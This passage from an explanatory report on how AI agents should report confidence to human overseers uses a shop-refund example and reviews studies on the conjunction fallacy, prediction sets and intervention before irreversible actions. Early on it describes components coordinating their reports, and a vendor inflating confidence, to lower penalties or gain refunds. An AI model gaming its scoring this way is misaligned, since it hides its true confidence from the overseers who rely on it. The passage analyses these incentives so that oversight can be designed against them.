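The shop should apply the rule to each step, not only to the combined figure. Reports of 0.96 and 0.75 have the same product as 0.90 and 0.80, so scoring the product can't show which pair is accurate. Scoring every step also rewards the receipt reader for accuracy when its report doesn't affect the minimum. It also removes the gain from merging steps, provided a merged step counts as right only when all its parts are right. The shop must still fix the definitions of the steps, because a component could otherwise raise its average score by adding trivial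 steps that are certain to be right.

Someone has to check whether a step was right before it can be scored, but checking a random sample is enough. If the shop audits one step in twenty and multiplies each penalty by twenty, the expected penalty stays the same. The penalty must also outweigh anything the vendor gains from a high report. Reporting 0.85 instead of an honest 0.80 adds only 0.0025 to the expected Brier penalty, which a vendor might accept if the higher number triggers an automatic refund that the vendor is paid for. A scoring rule also doesn't prevent forgery, since a receipt reader that reports its confidence accurately may still be confident about a good fake.

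Components that share a reward can defeat separate scoring by coordinating. Suppose two fraud checks assign probabilities of 0.90 and 0.50 to a customer being genuine. If they report these honestly, their total Brier penalty is 0.26 if the customer is genuine and 1.06 if not. If both report 0.70 instead, the totals are 0.18 and 0.98, so coordinating lowers their penalty in either case. But the shop no longer learns that one check was much more confident than the other. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, note that experts who disagree about the same event have such an opportunity under every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning a rule where only honest reports get the best expected score.

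They also show how to remove it by making each expert's reward depend on the other experts' reports. As *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains, the total reward then depends only on the average report, and changing the average makes the group worse off in at least one outcome. The two fraud checks would gain nothing by both reporting 0.70, because that is already the average of their honest reports.

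## What people overseeing an AI system can read from the result

The shop's manager has to decide whether to pay the refund, refuse it or send it for review. Before ordering a review, the manager needs to know what it should check and whether its result could change the decision.

Suppose a wrong decision costs the shop $40, whether it pays a refund it doesn't owe or refuses one it does. A full review costs $10 and is always right. If p is the probability that the shop owes the refund, paying without a review has an expected cost of $40 × (1 − p), which is more than $10 whenever p is below 0.75. This threshold depends on the shop's costs, and the only number that comes from the AI system is p.

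If the shop owes the refund only when all three document steps are right and the customer is genuine, p is 0.58, the figure from the Bayesian network, so the manager should order a review. The table shows what the manager could learn from four other results if the confidences behind them are accurate.

| Result | What it means | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80, the minimum of the three document steps | The judgement about the clause is the least certain step, and all three steps are right at most 80% of the time | "The refund is right four times in five" |
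| 0.684, their product | All three steps are right about 68% of the time, if their errors are independent | "The refund is wrong 32% of the time" |
| 0.84, a Bayesian posterior | The customer is probably genuine, given both fraud checks and an even prior | "The shop owes the refund with probability 0.84" |
| 0.64 to 1, belief and plausibility | The fraud checks establish that the customer is genuine with probability 0.64, and neither gives evidence of fraud | "The estimate is 0.82, plus or minus 0.18" |

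The minimum and the posterior are both above 0.75, so a manager who mistook either for p would pay without a review. The product would lead to the right action here, but it leaves out the risk of fraud. It is also not the probability of a correct refund if the agent can reach the right answer despite a faulty step. These misreadings are guesses based on what each number leaves out, not findings from experiments.

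### Choosing what to check

The least certain step is an obvious place to start, but it isn't always the best one. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, use a standard definition of the value of information:

value of information = expected loss without it − expected loss with it.

Both losses assume that the person takes the best action given what they know. Suppose the manager has time to settle only one question about the refund before paying or refusing it. Without any check, the manager would pay, because 0.58 is more than half. Checking the judgement about the clause would prevent a $40 mistake in the 20% of cases where it is wrong, so the check is worth $8. By the same calculation, settling whether the customer is genuine is worth $6.20, checking the clause itself $4 and checking the receipt $2.

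If a specialist charges $7 to confirm the judgement and looking up the customer's payment record costs $1, the manager should look up the record, because the net gain is $5.20, compared with a net gain of $1 from using the specialist. A check that couldn't change the decision would be worth nothing, however uncertain the step.

### How people judge compound events

A manager who sees only the separate step confidences has to combine them mentally. Maya Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973) tested how people do this by having them choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. Their choices suggested that they judged the probability of the series to be too close to that of its parts, overestimating the chance that every event would happen and underestimating the chance that at least one would.

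*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes a choice between two bets. People could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red, or on drawing red seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag in which 90% were red. Most preferred the second bet, although the probability of drawing seven reds is 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48. An agent with seven independent steps, each with a 0.90 chance of being right, has the same chance of getting them all right.

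The best-known experiments on this subject concern a more basic mistake, the conjunction fallacy, which is judging "A and B" to be more probable than A or B alone. That judgment can never be correct. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman named Linda who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second option.

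Expertise in the subject didn't prevent the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 physicians to rank a patient's possible symptoms by probability. For a patient with a blood clot in the lungs, the options might include partial paralysis, which is unusual for this condition, and partial paralysis with shortness of breath, which is typical. When physicians ranked such options side by side, an average of 91% ranked the pair as more probable than the unusual symptom alone.

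Adding a plausible cause can have the same effect. At a forecasting conference in 1982, one group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. An agent's account of its work may likewise become more convincing as the agent adds plausible steps, even though each added step could also be wrong.

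### Replications and disputes

Researchers have replicated the conjunction fallacy many times, but they disagree about its cause. Some people might take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out with a version that made clear she might or might not also be a feminist. The error rate was still 57%. In another version, graduate students who had taken several statistics courses rated the two original statements separately, and their error rate was 36%.

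Gerd Gigerenzer objected that, if probabilities are frequencies, the rules of probability don't apply to one-off events such as Linda's career. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) reports an experiment that used repeated events, such as rain and wind. Some questions were about frequencies, because earlier studies had found this can reduce errors. The 83 participants still committed the conjunction fallacy in 49% of 996 responses.

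The paper attributes such errors to random variation in people's estimates, not to a faulty rule. If two probabilities are nearly equal, small random errors will often put them in the wrong order. But if the errors are equally likely in either direction, this should happen at most half the time, so random variation alone can't explain error rates of 85% or 91%.

Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, found no correlation between how inconsistent people's estimates were and how often they committed the conjunction fallacy. They treat this as evidence against the random-variation explanation, but a study with only 29 participants could have missed a modest correlation.

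### Combining step confidences by eye

The experiments by Nilsson and colleagues are also the closest to the manager's task. Students first learned how often each of several boxes produced a particular kind of marble. They then estimated the probability of drawing specified marbles from two boxes. The draws were independent, so the right answer was the product of the two probabilities.

In the first experiment, more practice helped students put the combined probabilities in the right order, but it didn't reduce their overestimates, which averaged 0.18 in the first round and 0.17 in the second. The second experiment, with 41 students, tested whether a reminder would help by letting half of them see their own estimates for the separate boxes while they judged the combinations.

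| | Estimates hidden | Estimates visible |
|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate of the combined probability | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Correlation with the true probability | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Share of answers with a conjunction fallacy | 58% | 41% |

Showing the separate numbers therefore helped, but it didn't make people combine them correctly. The difference in the last row could be due to chance. By the final round, 8 of the 20 students who could see their estimates almost never committed the fallacy, while 6 committed it nearly every time. Beyth-Marom (1981) also concluded, in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, that people use different strategies for these judgements.

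One strategy is to take a weighted average. Nilsson and colleagues compared multiplication with this formula:

estimate = 0.8 × lower probability + 0.2 × higher probability.

The average predicted the answers better for 18 of the 21 students who couldn't see their earlier estimates, and for 10 of the 20 who could. For two steps at 0.90 and 0.80, the average gives 0.82, while the product is 0.72 and the minimum is 0.80. A manager who reasons this way would therefore have more confidence in the result than even the weakest-link rule gives.

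Most of these students had taken a statistics course, and they had only two independent events to combine. A manager who has to combine twenty related steps has a harder task, so software should probably do the calculation.

### What users infer from an explanation

Users of AI systems often see an explanation but no probability. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge answers without one. Participants read a question, a model's answer and its explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The table compares their estimates with probabilities the researchers calculated from the model's token probabilities, which participants didn't see.

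| Model and questions | AUROC, model's probability | AUROC, participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' token probabilities helped indicate which answers were right, but little of this information reached the participants, who were also generally too confident in the answers to the multiple-choice questions.

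In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied how confident the explanation sounded and how long it was. Participants trusted an answer less when it began "I am not sure" and more when the explanation was longer. Long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is A", a difference that could be due to chance.

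Steyvers and colleagues then reanalysed the same responses, selecting those in which the explanation's wording happened to match the model's probability. In these, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. The researchers didn't test a system that adjusts its wording. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate. They could better recognise a doubtful answer but usually didn't know enough to replace it, so a warning is more useful to a manager who can look something up or ask a specialist.

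Most of the participants were not experts, and the models are now old. Steyvers and colleagues also chose the questions so that the models' confidence varied widely, which made the models less accurate than they would have been on an ordinary sample. The gaps may therefore be larger or smaller for specialists who use current models.

### Prediction sets

A system can also display a conformal prediction set, like those Saka used to decide which court cases needed human review. A larger set of possible answers indicates more uncertainty. If the refund agent is unsure which clause applies, it could show two clauses for the manager to compare. If the set for the final decision contained both "pay" and "refuse", the manager would learn only that the system can't decide.

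Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested conformal sets in a randomised trial with 450 people. Participants recognised objects in photographs, emotions in online comments or types of names in sentences. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw conformal sets of varying size. The two kinds of set contained the right answer about equally often.

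People shown conformal sets were the most accurate on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they got 59.1% right, compared with 55.4% for those who always saw three options. The conformal sets didn't consistently make people faster. Because these sets were smaller on average, we can't tell from the trial how much of the improvement came from shorter lists and how much from the information about uncertainty.

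On two of the three tasks, the model's first choice was right more often than people who had its help. On the emotion task, it was right 67.2% of the time. An overseer who overrules the model can therefore lower accuracy, even when the display helps them do better than they would alone.

Hullman and colleagues are more cautious about prediction sets. A set doesn't show which of its members is more likely, so the user has to guess. The target rate for including the right answer is also an average over many cases, so sets that include it 95% of the time overall may do so less often in difficult cases.

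A calibrated probability is easier to use, provided the person has no relevant information that the model lacks. They can then decide by comparing it with a threshold, such as 0.75 for the refund. But a manager may remember a phone call with the customer that the file doesn't mention. Hullman and colleagues show that in such cases, following the model's probability can lead to a worse decision than using everything the manager knows. The manager should adjust the probability for the call, but not for a suspicious receipt that the agent has already taken into account.

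Their theory doesn't contradict the trial. Cresswell and colleagues compared conformal sets with fixed lists and with no help. They deliberately withheld the model's probabilities and the order of its answers, so they didn't test whether a set works better than a calibrated probability.

### Reporting rules in medicine and intelligence

The World Health Organization and many other guideline groups assess medical evidence with GRADE, a system that uses a form of the weakest-link rule. A panel rates the certainty of the evidence about each outcome of a treatment as high, moderate, low or very low, and decides which outcomes are critical to the decision. The overall certainty is normally the lowest rating among the critical outcomes.

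For example, a drug might have high-certainty evidence that it prevents strokes but only low-certainty evidence about whether it causes serious bleeding. If both outcomes are critical, the overall certainty is low, so the rating reflects the weak evidence about harm despite the strong evidence of benefit.

The rule discards every grade above the lowest. A treatment with one poorly studied critical outcome gets the same overall rating as a treatment with four. The result can also depend on which outcomes the panel calls critical, just as the minimum in a pipeline depends on which inputs the designer includes. A low grade doesn't mean the treatment probably fails. GRADE panels report the estimated size of each effect separately.

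ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203) instead separates likelihood from confidence in the basis for a judgement. It also tells analysts to explain what causes their uncertainty and, where appropriate, to name developments that would change it. A report on the refund might read: "The clause probably covers the item (80%). We have low confidence in this judgement because the agent has not read the appendix."

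A manager who reads this knows that 80% is the current estimate and that reading the appendix could change it. But "low confidence" has no agreed numerical meaning, so two analysts may use it differently and software can't combine it with other figures. Readers may also take it to mean that the event is unlikely.

### A display with three parts

A display for the refund agent could show "Refund owed: 58%. Least certain step: whether the clause covers the item (80%). Fraud checks: no conflict." The manager can compare the 58% with the threshold, use the least certain step to choose what to check, and see whether the fraud checks conflict.

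The conflict flag matters because an overall probability can hide a conflict. With an even prior, p would be 0.34 whether two equally reliable fraud checks contradicted each other or the shop had run no fraud checks. The manager can use the flag to distinguish the two cases.

None of the experiments described here tested this display with users. Steyvers and colleagues tested explanations, Cresswell and colleagues tested prediction sets, and Nilsson and colleagues tested reminders of separate probabilities. Wang and colleagues' audit-risk system flagged conflicts, but they reported no results for the flag.

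The display also needs an overall probability calibrated against the outcomes of whole refunds, which calibrated steps don't guarantee. The least confident step, which the display names, may not be the faulty one. Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the step number alone. A Bayesian network can be used to estimate the most likely fault after a known failure, but this display appears before anyone knows the outcome.

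Showing what kind of doubt the agent has might help. Matsnev asked agents for separate numbers for their confidence in the next action and their uncertainty about what the user wanted. An agent that is unsure which of several similar products to choose should proceed carefully, while one that doesn't know the customer's size should ask.

Matsnev tested this on household and shopping tasks, half of which left out important details. He measured F1, which is high only if the agent asks questions in most of the unclear tasks and few of the clear ones. On the household tasks, F1 was on average 73% higher with two numbers than with a single confidence number. The test measured when agents asked questions, so it doesn't show that a human overseer would benefit from seeing both numbers.

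A trial could randomly assign managers to see either the overall probability alone or the full display for the same refunds. It should compare the expected costs of the managers' decisions, including the cost of any checks they ordered, and not just how often they were right. Hullman and colleagues point out that a sensible decision can turn out badly and that some errors cost more than others.

### When an error can't be undone

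Even a perfectly calibrated probability doesn't determine whether a person should step in. The threshold of 0.75 is right only if reviewers never make mistakes. If they get one refund in five wrong, a review costs $10 plus an expected $8 in mistakes, or $18 in total. Paying the refund without review at p = 0.58 has an expected cost of about $17, so the review is no longer worthwhile. Lin and colleagues describe the general principle as learning to defer. An agent should hand over a case when a person's decision is expected to be better by more than the review costs, and this may not be the case the agent is least sure about.

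The value of intervening also depends on what would happen otherwise. Lin and colleagues discuss intervention advantage, the expected result of intervening now minus that of letting the agent continue. Two runs with the same risk of failure can have very different intervention advantages.

Suppose an agent is about to issue two $200 refunds, each with a 30% chance of being wrong. One is a bank transfer that the shop can't reverse. The other is store credit, and the shop always notices a mistake before the customer spends the credit and can cancel it for $2. A $10 review that is always right would prevent an expected loss of $60 on the transfer, for a net gain of $50. On the store credit, the review would prevent an expected loss of only $0.60, for a net loss of $9.40.

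A review can't recover the money once the agent has sent the transfer, so a rough warning before the transfer is more useful than a more accurate one after it. Waiting may give the agent time to gather evidence that makes a review unnecessary, but it also risks letting an irreversible action go ahead. The display should therefore also show whether the shop can undo the agent's next action.

Designers can also restrict irreversible actions in advance. Lin and colleagues suggest that such broad limits may prevent the worst harm when confidence estimates for individual actions are inaccurate. For example, the shop could require a person to approve every large bank transfer, whatever confidence the agent reports.
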